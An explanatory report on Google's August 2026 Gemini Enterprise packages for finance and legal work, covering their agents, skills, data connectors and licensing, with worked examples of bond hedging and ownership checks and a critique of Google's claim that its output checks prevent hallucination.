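# Google's Gemini Enterprise plans for finance and legal work

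## What Google launched in August 2026

On 25 August 2026, Google Cloud, the Google division that sells computing services to businesses, announced two packages of AI software, Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services and Gemini Enterprise for Legal. The first is for people in capital markets and corporate banking, who issue bonds, run trading desks and lend to companies. The second is for law firms and companies' legal departments. Both started in preview, which means their features and support may still change before general availability.

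Google announced the two packages in separate press releases, promising a "purpose-built agentic AI solution" for finance in one (Google Cloud, 2026) and for lawyers in the other (Google Cloud, 2026). It described the two as the first in a series of industry packages.

The word "plans" comes from the press. TechRadar used it two days later in the headline *Google unveils Gemini AI plans specifically for legal and finance workers*, though the article mostly calls them editions. TechRadar noted that Google had disclosed no pricing for either product, although "plan" suggests a monthly price. ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal technology, found neither a price nor a date for general availability in the legal launch materials. Still, "the finance plan" and "the legal plan" are easier to use than the official names, which Google has since changed.

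### The platform underneath

Both plans use AI models (trained systems that take a request and produce text) from a platform Google already sold, and neither plan is a new model itself. Google Cloud's product page for the legal plan, *Purpose-built to streamline legal work*, lists model routing among the features the plan inherits. With routing, the software sends bulk administrative work to a fast, cheap model and keeps the expensive ones for harder analysis. According to both releases, an industry package "may include" model optimizations for its field, but neither plan's list of components has one.

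Google launched the platform, Gemini Enterprise, on 9 October 2025. In the launch post, Google's *Gemini Enterprise*, chief executive Sundar Pichai described a conversational platform through which employees can question their company's documents, data and applications, and build AI agents or use ready-made ones. Axios' *Google unifies its AI for business efforts with Gemini Enterprise* (2025) reports that the ready-made agents covered research, coding, data science and customer engagement, that a finder helped customers sort through thousands more from Google's partners, and that the platform worked inside rivals' software such as Microsoft 365 and Salesforce. The general approach of the August 2026 launch was therefore already in place, but the platform had nothing specific to bankers or lawyers.

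Google spent part of 2026 rebuilding the platform. The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026) reports that Google used its Cloud Next conference to rename Vertex AI, its toolkit for developers, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google also folded Agentspace, an older employee assistant, into Gemini Enterprise. Employees gained reusable instructions for their agents and a gallery of agents from outside companies, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. In *Google's Vertical AI Bet*, the analyst firm Futurum Group argues that the finance and legal plans depended on this work, because the links to outside systems, inherited permissions, encryption controls and cited answers had to exist before anyone could package them for one industry.

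The platform's release notes, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* (2026), support that reading. They list the link to the legal service Courtroom5 under 15 July, in the same batch as links to AllTrails, a hiking app, and Taskrabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. Six weeks later, Google listed Courtroom5 as part of the legal plan. At least one item in the August package was therefore already part of the general platform.

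Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, argued in the launch post *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services* (2026) that financial work needs both a capable model and deep links to the systems that bankers trust. He named four further requirements: expertise written down as reusable instructions, secure connections to data, agents that can act inside real work, and outside partners.

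The core of this argument seems right, though it is also convenient for a company that sells integration. No model can have learned this morning's bond price or the contents of a client's confidential file in training. That is a reason for a firm to have connections to such data, but not necessarily to buy them in a bundle, since Gemini Enterprise customers can also build their own. The bundle saves them that labour, but Google has not quantified the saving.

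### How the parts fit together

The terms used in the plans are easiest to explain with an example. Suppose a lawyer has finished a brief and wants to check that every case it cites is real and supports the point it is cited for. The legal plan includes the instructions and the database needed for this.

A plain chatbot would answer from what its model learned in training. The answer might well be right, but the chatbot might also confirm a case that no court ever decided and give a plausible reference number for it. When an AI model presents a false statement or invented source as fact, this is usually called hallucination.

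An agent is an AI system that uses tools and data to carry out a task in several steps, instead of giving a single answer. Here it would collect the citations from the brief, look each one up, compare the brief's account with the court's opinion and list any problems.

The order of those steps can come from a skill, a reusable package of instructions for one kind of task. Google lists citation verification among the skills for the legal plan. Such a skill might tell the agent to check the court, the year and the parties' names, and to flag any quotation that doesn't match the original. It doesn't change the model. Its main benefit is consistency, because nobody has to retype the instructions for each brief. Google had made skills generally available on the platform only in June, and only to organizations on an approved list.

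A connector is a link that lets an agent search or act in another system. The legal plan includes a connector to CourtListener, a database of court decisions from the non-profit Free Law Project. In Free Law Project's announcement (2026), executive director Michael Lissner said the link brings "grounded, verifiable legal information" to legal teams inside tools they already use.

The agent and the database need a common format for requests and replies, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) supplies. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources and tools. It appeals to suppliers because a database owner can build one MCP server for many AI applications instead of building a separate link for each. An agent may be able to change records through MCP as well as read them, depending on what the supplier allows.

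Once the agent has the opinions, it can write its report from their text and cite each one. This is called grounding, which means basing an answer on retrieved documents or data and not only on what the model learned in training. The lawyer can then check the report against the cited opinions, which is still necessary because an agent can retrieve the right opinion and misread it.

Suppose one of the cited cases is under appeal, and the firm also uses another company's agent to follow court dockets. The first agent could hand the question about the appeal to that agent through Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing work between software agents. The second agent would work out its own steps, whereas a database or tool connected through MCP returns what an agent requests. Since June 2026, Gemini Enterprise administrators have been able to pick both A2A agents and MCP servers from one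 catalogue, and to allow or block traffic to each.

### Five parts for finance, four for law

Google lists five components for the finance plan and four for the legal plan.

| Component | Finance plan | Legal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Central agent that Google manages | Financial Research agent | None |
| Skills | More than 50, for work such as credit risk assessment, portfolio monitoring and summaries of market news | Brief drafting, citation verification, contract management, tracking of new regulation, replies to people who request their personal data; no total given |
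| Connectors | 13, mostly to market data, company filings and business records | 11, to document stores, evidence-review software, legal research and specialist legal AI |
| Partners | Outside companies' agents, with consultancies for installation | Outside companies' agents, with consultancies for installation |
| Platform | Gemini Enterprise, with central controls and audit logs | Gemini Enterprise, with central controls and audit logs |

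The last row may overstate what the plans add. Google describes the platform in identical words in both releases, and a company that already runs Gemini Enterprise already has it. For that company, the finance plan adds four things and the legal plan adds three. Google gives the same count for the legal plan in an answer to a customer question on the legal page, which says that the plan adds skills, connectors and specialist agents, and that the customer inherits everything else.

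The only real structural difference between the plans, shown in the top row, is that the finance plan has a central agent and the legal plan doesn't. Google built and manages this agent, which takes a research question and returns a report with its sources. The Next Web's *Google Cloud has launched Gemini Enterprise for Legal* describes the legal plan as four pieces "rather than a single assistant". ComplexDiscovery likewise found no Google-built application in it for reviewing electronic evidence, a large part of litigation work. For that review, the plan connects to specialist products such as Everlaw and RelativityOne.

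Google has since made the contrast slightly less clear. In early December, its legal page offered "ready-to-use agents from Google" alongside its partners' agents. The page did not name any Google agent for law, so it is unclear what these agents are or whether they do more than the platform's general agents.

The difference makes the legal plan harder to evaluate. An outside tester could give the Financial Research agent a hundred questions and score the answers, but the legal plan has no one thing to test. The quality of a lawyer's result will depend on which skill ran, which database the firm has connected and whether a partner's agent did part of the work, so two law firms with the same plan could get quite different results.

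Google calls the legal plan a plugin. Its skills and agents appear in the Google app that employees already use, so employees don't have to log into a separate application. A bank can use the Financial Research agent in that app too, but it can also call the agent from its own software.

### From August to December

On 8 October 2026, just over six weeks after launching the plans as products in their own right, Google held an event called Gemini at Work. In *Gemini at Work 2026*, Kurian (2026) introduced the Gemini agent, a "single, universal agent for work", and listed specialization for finance and legal teams among the related announcements. The plans were now specialist tools for a general assistant.

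Users give this assistant an objective and come back to finished work. Dotson (2026) reported in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work* that it runs in Google's office software, Microsoft 365, Slack and elsewhere. It keeps one memory across all of them. It can also create smaller agents that have their own email addresses and can access only the context people give them. After completing a task with the assistant, a user can ask it to turn the work into a skill, so a bank or law firm can add its own skills to Google's set without writing them from scratch.

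Few customers could try any of this in October. Sood (2026) reported in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that the Gemini agent was in private preview for enterprise customers. Dotson reported that customers could already choose Anthropic's Claude models for the agent as well as Google's own, but Google Cloud's platform page lists Gemini models for now and others as "coming soon". Google also warns there that not every feature shown is available yet.

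Google also changed the plans' names. Google Cloud's page for the finance plan was titled *Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services* on 25 August and *Gemini for financial services* by 4 December. The legal page was using "Gemini for legal" by 3 December. October seems the most likely month for the change. *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as 'universal agent for work'* (Li, 2026) still used the name "Gemini Enterprise app" on 8 October, but on 20 October Google launched a third industry package, for public agencies, with a name that followed the new pattern (MeriTalk, *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users*, 2026). This evidence is circumstantial, since Google could have used the new pattern for a new product before updating the older pages.

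The product itself seems to have stayed the same. Apart from the name, the August and December versions of the finance page match almost word for word, with the same agent, the same "more than 50 skills" and the same list of data suppliers. Google still uses "Gemini Enterprise" for the Standard and Plus editions of the platform. The naming is confusing, and it already was when the platform launched and CIO Dive pointed out that "Gemini" meant both Google's chatbot and the family of models behind it.

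The finance plan's page still labelled it "In preview" on 4 December 2026, more than three months after the launch. The legal plan's page gave no release stage on 3 December, so its last clearly stated status is the preview Google announced in August. Preview status matters to a firm that wants to build its routines around either plan, because Google can remove products that are in preview. In July 2026 it removed an idea-generation agent from Gemini Enterprise while the agent was still in public preview, and directed its users to the general assistant instead.

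## The Financial Research agent

Google's Financial Research agent is separate from the Gemini assistant that employees use for general office work. Kurian gave the deal memo as an example of the work involved. To write one, an analyst has to draw on licensed market data, the bank's own models and confidential client files.

Deutsche Bank (2026), a design partner, says the agent combines finance-specific personas, specialised skills and controlled access to data. A persona is a predefined role, so a lending team and a trading desk could presumably ask about the same company and get different reports. The agent can produce client briefings, financial analyses and other research material.

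Neither company has published a technical description of the agent. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* don't mention it in any entry from 1 August to 22 October 2026, a period that includes its launch. Google has disclosed much more about two general research agents it released four months earlier, and they are the best guide to how this one probably works.

### The Deep Research agents of April 2026

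On 21 April 2026 Google released two agents for developers, Deep Research and Deep Research Max, which both run on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. In *Deep Research Max*, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) recommended the standard agent when a person is waiting for the answer, and Max for background work, such as writing due diligence reports overnight so that analysts have them in the morning.

Google had offered developers an earlier version since December 2025. The April agents could also use MCP to search a company's own data and paid databases. Developers could combine those sources with the open web or turn off web access. Google said it was working with FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook on their MCP servers, and all three became connectors in the finance plan.

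Analytics Vidhya's *Google Deep Research Max* (2026) gives typical figures for one task. Tokens are pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

| | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | About 80 | About 160 |
| Input | About 250,000 tokens | About 900,000 tokens |
| Cost | $1 to $3 | $3 to $5 |
| Time | 5 to 10 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |

Google hasn't said whether the Financial Research agent is a version of Deep Research. The shared suppliers suggest that it is, and Haas and Tadepalli wrote that the research infrastructure behind Deep Research already powered several other Google products, including Google Finance. But the security controls differ. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, customers of the preview version can't use their own encryption keys, put the agent inside Google's network perimeter or fix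 the region where their data stays. Google advertises all three for the finance plan. If the finance agent is based on Deep Research, Google must have added these controls, and it may have changed other things too.

The model behind the agent is also unknown. Google's launch release and product page don't name one, and the model routing that Google advertises for the plan suggests there may be more than one. The obvious candidates have changed since the launch. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer Google model, reached the Gemini Enterprise app on 13 October, and two days later administrators could add Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the app's model menu. The release notes for these changes cover the app in general, so they don't show which model runs the finance agent. A bank that tests the agent before relying on it would need to know when the model changes so that it can test again,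 because a different model can produce different results.

### From question to report

Suppose a trader manages $100 million of bonds and expects interest rates to rise. She asks the agent how much the portfolio would lose if yields rose by half a percentage point, and how to reduce the risk.

The agent first needs a plan. With Deep Research, a developer can ask to see the plan before any research starts. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the first request returns a proposed plan instead of a report, the user asks for changes, and the research begins once the user approves. The version on Google Cloud accepts only single requests, so this back-and-forth wouldn't work there as described. Google doesn't say whether the finance agent offers it. Reviewing the plan would help the trader, since a wrong assumption is much easier to fix in a plan than in a finished report.

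Skills determine how the agent carries out the work. Dito's *Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services*, a post from a company that installs Google Cloud products, describes skills that apply a firm's report format, pull a particular set of data or follow a set research method. A bond-risk skill could therefore specify which measure of risk the bank uses. Dito also points out that somebody at the bank has to decide which of its internal models is authoritative. If two departments disagree, the agent can't settle that from the documents.

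The agent then searches for the list of bonds, each bond's sensitivity to interest rates, and the price of whatever the trader might use as a hedge. The list would come from the bank's own systems and the rest from market data, all through MCP. Deep Research searches in rounds, reading what it has found before searching again. Some figures may not be in any source, such as the rate sensitivity of a privately placed bond. Google Cloud advises Deep Research users to tell the agent explicitly to report a missing figure as unavailable instead of estimating it. A finance skill could include that instruction, though Google hasn't said that any does.

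Now the agent can calculate. The usual measure of a bond's sensitivity to interest rates is duration. A portfolio with a duration of 6 loses about 6% of its value when yields rise by one percentage point, so a rise of half a point costs the trader about $3 million:

loss ≈ 6 × 0.005 × $100,000,000 = $3,000,000

Cutting the duration to 4 would reduce the loss to about $2 million. She could do this by selling a third of the bonds and holding cash, but it is usually quicker to sell bond futures. These are contracts whose price falls when yields rise, so someone who has sold them gains. If each contract has a price of $110,000 and a duration of 6, the number to sell is:

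contracts ≈ (6 − 4) × $100,000,000 ÷ (6 × $110,000) ≈ 303

When yields rise by half a point, each contract earns her about $3,300. The 303 contracts together earn about $1 million, which covers a third of the loss on the bonds.

This is an approximation. Prices fall slightly less than duration predicts because the relationship between price and yield is curved. On a portfolio like this one, the difference might be around $50,000. The assumption that all yields move together is a more serious problem. If yields on her bonds rose by 0.7 points and the yields behind the futures rose by only 0.3, the bonds would lose $4.2 million and the futures would earn $0.6 million. She would lose $3.6 million overall, even though she followed the suggestion and its arithmetic was correct.

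How the agent does arithmetic also matters, because a language model can make mistakes when it writes out a sum as text, while ordinary program code gives the same answer every time. Haas and Tadepalli listed code execution among the tools for the April agents. Google Cloud's list for its own version includes search tools and MCP but doesn't mention code. Google's material on the finance agent doesn't specify how it does calculations.

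Finally, the agent writes the report. Google Cloud says customers can tailor the documents and export results to Google's office programs or to Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In this case the report would probably give the expected loss, the suggested hedge and the sources. Google describes the hedges as suggestions and does not mention the agent placing trades.

### In the app, from other software and in spreadsheets

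The trader would most likely use the agent in the Gemini Enterprise app, where she types a question and reads the report herself.

The bank's other software can also call the agent without a person making the request. For example, when a company applies for an account, the bank's onboarding system could send the agent a request through A2A to research the company's owners and put the result in the file. To set up this kind of link, the bank's engineers need the address of the agent's "card", which describes the agent, and a way to prove that the calling software has permission. Elastic, a search-software company, used the same two pieces of information to test its own agent before connecting it to Gemini Enterprise.

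This way of working is convenient, but it makes review easier to skip. Google says that all of the agent's outputs include its four checks, so the onboarding system should receive them. If the system copies only the conclusion into the customer's file, the employee who approves the account may never see the checks. The bank might also let software accept any result above a certain confidence score, replacing a decision that a person used to make.

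Google Cloud offers add-ins for Excel and Google Sheets that read cell formulas and update tables. A side panel lets analysts go through a calculation step by step. This may be the best place to check the trader's hedge. If the formula for the 303 contracts is in a cell, she can see every input and change the duration, and the spreadsheet will recalculate the number of contracts. Google doesn't say whether the add-ins use the Financial Research agent or a general Gemini model, so it isn't clear that the agent's reports would include live formulas.

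### Four checks on the output

Google attaches four things to the agent's work to make it easier to check: citations, data snapshots, stated methods and confidence scores.

The citations appear in parentheses and point to company filings, transcripts of earnings calls or private databases. An analyst can use them to confirm in a minute that a figure is real, but not that the agent used it properly. Suppose the futures contract in the trader's example has a face value of $100,000, and the agent puts that in the formula instead of the $110,000 price. It would suggest selling 333 contracts instead of 303, and the citation would still lead to a real contract specification with the number the agent quoted. Citations also don't reveal relevant sources that the agent failed to find.

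Citations may also take some work to set up. On 16 October, Google Cloud added a setting that shows source links when Gemini Enterprise answers from a customer's own MCP server. The bank has to configure this setting itself. Google's note covers the platform and doesn't mention the finance agent, but a bank that plans to connect an in-house database should check that its citations appear.

A data snapshot is a copy of the data as it stood when the agent used it. Prices change by the second and companies sometimes restate their accounts, so an auditor who repeated the trader's request a month later would get different numbers. With the snapshot, the auditor can check whether the agent's answer fitted the data it used, but not whether that data was correct or current. The bank's list of holdings, for example, might already have been three days old.

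It is unclear how long the snapshots last. According to Google Cloud Security Community, Gemini Enterprise keeps a log of all prompts and responses for exactly 60 days to support audits, but Google doesn't say whether snapshots follow the same schedule. Questions about a loan or a trade can come up years later, so a bank would probably want to store its own copies.

The stated method explains how the agent got from the data to the answer. This check is the most likely to expose the mistake with the 333 contracts, because anyone who knows the formula would see the face value where the price should be. It would also show the trader that the agent had assumed all yields move together. But the check works only if the explanation is true and someone with the right training reads it. A log of the code that ran is strong evidence of what happened, while a paragraph the model writes afterwards is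 weaker, because the model could describe the correct formula after using a different one. Google provides summaries of the agent's intermediate reasoning for Deep Research, but it hasn't said which kind of explanation the finance agent gives.

Confidence scores are the hardest of the four to interpret. A score of 90% is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements with that score are right. A bank could test this by having analysts check 200 statements that the agent had scored at 90%. If about 180 were right, the bank could treat the score as accurate, but if only 150 were right, the gap would be much too large to be chance and the agent would be overconfident. Google has published no such test and doesn't explain how it calculates the scores.

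Even calibrated scores can be useless. An agent that is right 80% of the time could give every statement a score of 80%. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help an analyst decide which statements to check first.

It also matters how much of the report a score covers. If a report has 40 figures, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is about 45%. A reader who saw "98%" at the top could easily think the whole report was almost certainly correct. Google promises a score with every output, but doesn't say whether each figure gets its own score or the whole report gets one.

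### Google's claim about hallucination

On the finance plan's product page, Google Cloud answers a customer question by saying "Hallucination is prevented" by the four checks.

This claim is too strong because, as Google describes them, all four checks give a reader information about what the agent has already written, and none stops the agent from writing it. A program could compare every figure in a draft with the record it cites and delete any that don't match, but Google doesn't describe a step like this. Even if there is one, it would catch wrong numbers but miss a false explanation, such as a claim that profits fell because of a strike when the cause given in the filing is the cost of steel.

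The confidence scores also fit badly with the claim, because an agent that could not make a false statement would have little need to tell readers how sure it was. Google lists the scores among the things that prevent hallucination. It hasn't argued that they are about judgments and forecasts, where an honest answer can still be wrong, though that would be a reasonable defence.

Google's advice on Deep Research is more cautious. Google tells users to check the citations in every response to make sure the web sources are reputable. Its advice about missing figures implies that the agent may otherwise fill gaps with estimates, which would be hallucinations if the report presented them as facts. The finance agent may well do better because licensed databases are more dependable than the open web, though it could still misread them.

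A weaker version of the claim, that the four checks should make hallucinations easier to catch if people look, is easy to defend. An analyst who doubts a figure can quickly check it by following the citation, when she might otherwise have spent an hour looking for the source. Diario TI's *Google Cloud presenta Gemini Enterprise para el sector financiero* makes a similar point, that references and logs don't replace human review. A bank that believed the stronger version might cut back on review, and then the checks would catch very little.

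### The five advertised workflows

Google advertises the agent for five kinds of work. The trader's request falls under what Google calls portfolio resilience, which is meant for trading desks facing a sudden economic shock.

In its launch release, Google Cloud says the agent cuts the analysis of a complex bond portfolio's risk to "a sub-5-minute execution". The product page promises only an analysis "within minutes". Google has published no method for the five-minute figure, and doesn't give the size of the portfolio, the number of trials or the time the same work took before. The figure is plausible, even though it is shorter than the 5 to 10 minutes that Analytics Vidhya gives for the faster of the April agents, because analysing a known list of bonds is a narrower job than open-ended research. A spreadsheet can do the trader's sums instantly, so most of the time must go into collecting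 and cleaning the data. The agent may therefore offer little to a desk whose records are already tidy, and may take more than five minutes if the records are messy.

Banks must establish who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer" or KYC. When the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Google says the agent can do this by reading PDFs, spreadsheets and filings with the US securities regulator and mapping the chain of companies. Google aims this feature at private banking and at prime brokerage, which serves hedge funds.

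As an illustration, suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company, the holding company owns 50% of the bank's client, and she also owns 5% of the client directly. Her total stake is:

(60% × 50%) + 5% = 30% + 5% = 35%

If the bank has to identify everyone who owns more than 25%, a threshold assumed for this example, it has to identify her. Countries set different thresholds and count indirect stakes differently, so a bank has to apply the rules currently in force where it operates.

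Multiplying the stakes is easy, but finding all of them may not be. If the holding company instead owned 40% of the client, her indirect stake would be 24% and her total 29%, still above the threshold. But if one register spelled her name differently and the agent took her for two people, it would report one owner with 24% and another with 5%. Both would fall below the threshold, so neither would need checking, even though every figure in the report would have a correct citation.

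Rules based on control can give a different answer from rules based on ownership. In the original example, her 60% of the holding company would normally let her decide how it votes its entire 50% of the client. With her own 5%, she could direct 55% of the votes, even though her economic share is only 35%. The agent would need to state which test it had applied, because an employee couldn't tell from the 35% figure alone.

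In the adviser insights workflow, the agent prepares material for the bankers who look after clients. Before a meeting, it might summarise a company's results, note that much of its debt has a variable interest rate and suggest a product that protects against rising rates. The banker can check the results and the debt from the citations. Whether the product suits the client is a judgment that depends on things that may not be in any document, such as the owner's plan to sell the business next year. Google says the workflow leads to better conversations and more loyal clients. It also advertises higher "conversion", meaning more sales, so a bank testing the workflow should measure whether the recommendations were good for clients as well as whether clients accepted them.

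The credit workflow looks for mispriced bonds and loans. Investors demand higher yields from riskier borrowers, so an agent can compare a company's bonds with those of similar companies and flag any with unusually high or low yields. If one manufacturer's bonds yield 6.4% and its closest competitors' bonds yield 5.8%, the manufacturer's bonds may be a bargain, or other investors may know about a lawsuit that the agent missed.

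Google promises the agent can spot such cases before the wider market reacts. That seems optimistic for a product any bank can buy. If several banks send the same question to the same agent with the same licensed data, they will tend to find the same bonds, and the first to trade will remove most of the profit. A bank's advantage would have to come from its own data and skills. Google also says the workflow lowers "back-office risk", but doesn't explain how finding a mispriced bond would do this.

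In the remaining workflow, the agent helps banks win the job of issuing bonds. A company that wants to borrow usually hears pitches from several banks, each with a presentation on market conditions, recent deals by similar companies and the interest rate the company might pay. Google says the agent cuts the time needed to prepare these presentations "from days to minutes", so that bankers can approach more companies and reach them before their competitors do.

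Much of a pitch is routine assembly of recent data, so an agent is well suited to the task and seems likely to save a lot of time on the first draft. But Google doesn't say whether "minutes" refers to a draft or to a presentation that a bank would show a client. If the agent writes a draft in ten minutes and two bankers then spend an afternoon checking the deals and the pricing, the work has gone from days to an afternoon, which is still a good result but a much smaller time saving than Google advertises. As with the five-minute figure, Google has published no method, and Diario TI reported that the time savings were Google's own estimates, with no independent evaluation disclosed.

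## Licensed market data and partner agents

The trader's hedge and the banker's pitch both depend on data that Google doesn't own. Exchanges, rating agencies and data companies sell access to prices, ratings and deal records under contracts that can limit who within a firm sees them. According to A-Team Insight's *Now the MCP Layer is Commoditised, Are Entitlements the Next Challenge?*, a trading desk may see data that the same firm's compliance department can't. Google supplies the Financial Research agent and the connectors, but without the right contracts the agent could use little beyond public filings and the bank's own files.

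### The 13 data sources

Google named 13 sources at launch. The table lists each one under its main use, although the largest suppliers would fit in several rows.

| Type | Sources | What an agent might look up |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, indices and market analytics | CoinDesk Data & Indices, FactSet, Finnhub, LSEG, MSCI | How a bond's price would change if yields rose |
| Company accounts | Daloopa, Fiscal.ai, S&P Global | A manufacturer's operating profit over ten years |
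| Credit ratings and business records | Dun & Bradstreet, Moody's | A borrower's rating, or its parent company |
| Private markets | PitchBook | Who has invested in a start-up |
| Expert interviews | Guidepoint | A former executive's account of an industry |
| Public filings | SEC Edgar | A company's annual report |

Edgar, one of what Google Cloud calls its "licensed sources", is the US securities regulator's public database of company filings, which anyone can search for free. Much of what the suppliers of company accounts sell comes from the same filings. Their customers pay for figures that are already extracted, checked and arranged for comparison.

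Some connectors cover several types of data. MSCI (2026), best known for its share indices, also offers data on private funds, property, carbon emissions and portfolio risk through its connector.

### A request to FactSet, step by step

FactSet's connector could help a trader estimate how much her bonds would lose if yields rose by half a percentage point. According to Google Cloud's *FactSet's AI-Ready MCP Integration Now Live in Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services* (2026), the connector gives access to bond and derivatives tools, scenario analysis and hedge analytics.

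The bank must set up access before she can ask. Unique AI's *FactSet MCP Server Connection Guide* describes the process for a different AI platform, but it should be similar on Google's because FactSet controls the licence check. The bank first asks FactSet whether its contract includes MCP access. FactSet then authorises individual employees, who sign in with their own FactSet accounts. The sign-in uses OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a user without having the user's password, and it produces a token, a digital credential tied to that user. If the bank skips the contract step, the connection will fail even if its engineers have configured the software correctly.

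After that, a request would go roughly like this:

1. The agent gets a list of the FactSet tools that the trader's licence covers.
2. It chooses a scenario tool and turns her question into a structured request, with the bonds' identifiers and a yield rise of 0.5 percentage points.
3. FactSet's server checks her token and refuses any data outside her licence.
4. The server finds or calculates the figures and sends them back, identified as FactSet data.
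5. The agent puts the figures in its report and cites FactSet as the source.

Language models can be bad at arithmetic, but this matters less if the supplier does the calculation. MSCI says its own engines do all the risk calculations and the language model only translates the user's question and sends it to the right tool. The model can still mistranslate the question. If the agent asked for a rise of 0.05 points instead of 0.5, the trader would see a genuine source beside a loss of about $300,000 instead of $3 million.

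The supplier also needs her list of bonds to do this calculation, so confidential data has to leave the bank. MSCI promises not to keep a client's portfolio data after the session or share it with other clients.

Citations vary in how much they let a reader check. S&P Global's are unusually detailed, according to *S&P Global AI Data Portal* by Kensho, S&P Global's AI business. Clicking one opens the exact paragraph of the filing or transcript. For a figure from a database, the user sees the query that produced it and can run it again. But the links open S&P Global's desktop software, so a colleague without access might not be able to follow them. When FactSet announced its Google partnership, it promised auditable results but didn't specify what evidence users would receive, according to TechInformed's *FactSet Google Cloud deal tests audit trails for finance AI agents*.

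Kensho reports query accuracy of over 98% at RBC Capital Markets, which built the S&P Global portal into its own AI platform for 8,000 bankers. This is encouraging, though even at 98%, one query in fifty would go wrong. Kensho doesn't give the number of queries or explain how the answers were judged, and the result comes from RBC's platform, not Google's.

### Who pays for the data

The bank generally pays the supplier, often through a subscription it already has. PitchBook's *Help* calls this arrangement on Perplexity, an AI search service, "Bring Your Own License".

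An existing subscription isn't always enough, though. MSCI, which has the simplest terms, lets all its clients use the connector at no additional charge if they accept a contract supplement on AI. Morningstar (2026), which owns PitchBook, limits access to subscribers with either a software subscription that includes individual MCP access or a company-wide licence that covers it. FactSet may charge its existing customers more. Morales explains in *Connecting Perplexity with FactSet* that MCP access is separate from FactSet Workstation, the company's main desktop product, and tells Workstation users to ask FactSet about commercial terms.

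The other suppliers publish less. Kensho's *Overview* tells customers to email for trials and pricing. LSEG's *Trusted Financial Data for AI* promises to respect existing licences, but says availability on partners' platforms depends on licensing and a phased rollout. CoinDesk Data asks users for their own CoinDesk access key when they first connect.

A bank could therefore have to pay Google's fee, the data subscription and an extra fee for using the data with AI. None of these suppliers says that Google's fee covers its data.

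A-Team Insight notes that suppliers' contracts also limit what data customers may store, share internally or show to their own clients. These limits could affect two features Google advertises, because data snapshots store a supplier's data and a bond pitch shows it to a client. Google doesn't explain how either feature fits with the suppliers' terms, so a bank should ask each supplier before relying on them.

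### Which connectors were ready at launch

Google presented all 13 sources as part of the plan on 25 August 2026, but they were at different stages. CoinDesk Data (2026) announced that its cryptocurrency data was available that day, while Dun & Bradstreet (2026) announced links for customer onboarding, lending and underwriting. A few days before the launch, Google Cloud's *Connect a third-party data source* listed S&P Global, Moody's and Fiscal.ai, all in public preview.

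| Supplier | What the connector reaches | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|
| FactSet | Portfolio analytics, bond and derivatives tools, scenarios, hedging | Live |
| MSCI | Indices, private funds, property, sustainability, portfolio risk | Live |
| CoinDesk | Cryptocurrency prices, derivatives, blockchain data, news | Live |
| S&P Global | Company accounts, transcripts, historical market data | In public preview before the launch |
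| LSEG | Bond analytics, economic data, company accounts, forecasts, Reuters news | Announced in May |
| Dun & Bradstreet | Business records for onboarding and lending | Announced at launch |
| PitchBook | Private companies, investors, funds, deals | Expected "imminently" |

Morningstar announced a link to its own investment research along with the PitchBook link. Both are for eligible subscribers, and neither is live yet. Google's list of 13 includes PitchBook but not Morningstar.

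LSEG announced its Gemini Enterprise connector on 13 May, according to Mondo Visione, and in July it named Gemini as a supported platform. But Google's list did not include LSEG in August. Most likely, customers could already add LSEG's server themselves through Google's general option for custom MCP servers, and the finance plan offered a ready-made version.

A connector may also reach only part of the data a bank has licensed. LSEG was still planning to add historical share prices, ownership data and transcripts to its MCP server. An analyst might therefore see a figure on her LSEG screen that the agent couldn't retrieve.

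### Partner agents

The finance plan also gives customers access to agents from other companies. Dun & Bradstreet's Business Verification Agent checks companies that want to open accounts. FlowX has agents that check whether a loan file is complete, extract information from documents and reconcile records. Obin's agent does financial analysis for commercial lenders and private-market investors. S&P Global has a Data Retrieval Agent for multi-step research, and its Energy Horizons agents work with energy and sustainability data.

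S&P Global sells access to its data through both a connector and agents. The connector, Deterministic Retrieval, has more than 35 tools for looking up specific data and does no AI reasoning. The premium service, Adaptive Retrieval, uses more than 15 agents to work out which data a question needs, write the queries and combine the results.

Suppose an analyst at a bank asks which of five carmakers would suffer most from higher interest rates. With the connector, Google's agent would decide what to look up, perhaps each company's debt, interest costs and cash, and then compare the results. With an S&P Global agent, Google's agent could hand over the whole question and get back a comparison. The S&P agent may well search S&P's databases better, since people who know them designed it. But the bank would depend on a second company's reasoning as well as its data. Google promises its four checks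 for the Financial Research agent's outputs but makes no such promise for partners' agents.

It isn't clear which S&P Global service a Gemini customer gets. S&P Global (2025) had launched the Data Retrieval Agent, which Kensho built, on Gemini Enterprise by December 2025. Google's August list of connectors included only Deterministic Retrieval. Kensho's product page lists ready-made Adaptive Retrieval connectors only for Claude and ChatGPT, but its developer documentation, *Third Party Integrations*, also includes Gemini Enterprise.

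Dun & Bradstreet's Match Agent has the narrow job of finding a company's D-U-N-S Number, a unique business identifier, so that other agents can tell they are dealing with the same company. This would help if two registers spelled a holding company's name differently. It wouldn't solve the earlier problem of an owner whose name had two spellings, because the number identifies businesses, not people.

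### Why suppliers work with several AI companies

Data companies have little reason to give Google exclusive access. They earn money from subscriptions, and a bank that prefers another company's AI will still want to use its FactSet or LSEG data there. MCP also makes it fairly cheap to serve another platform. FactSet fully released its MCP server in December 2025, eight months before Google's finance plan existed, after a trial with 45 firms and more than 800 users (FactSet, 2025). In July 2026, LSEG listed six outside AI and data platforms, including Google's.

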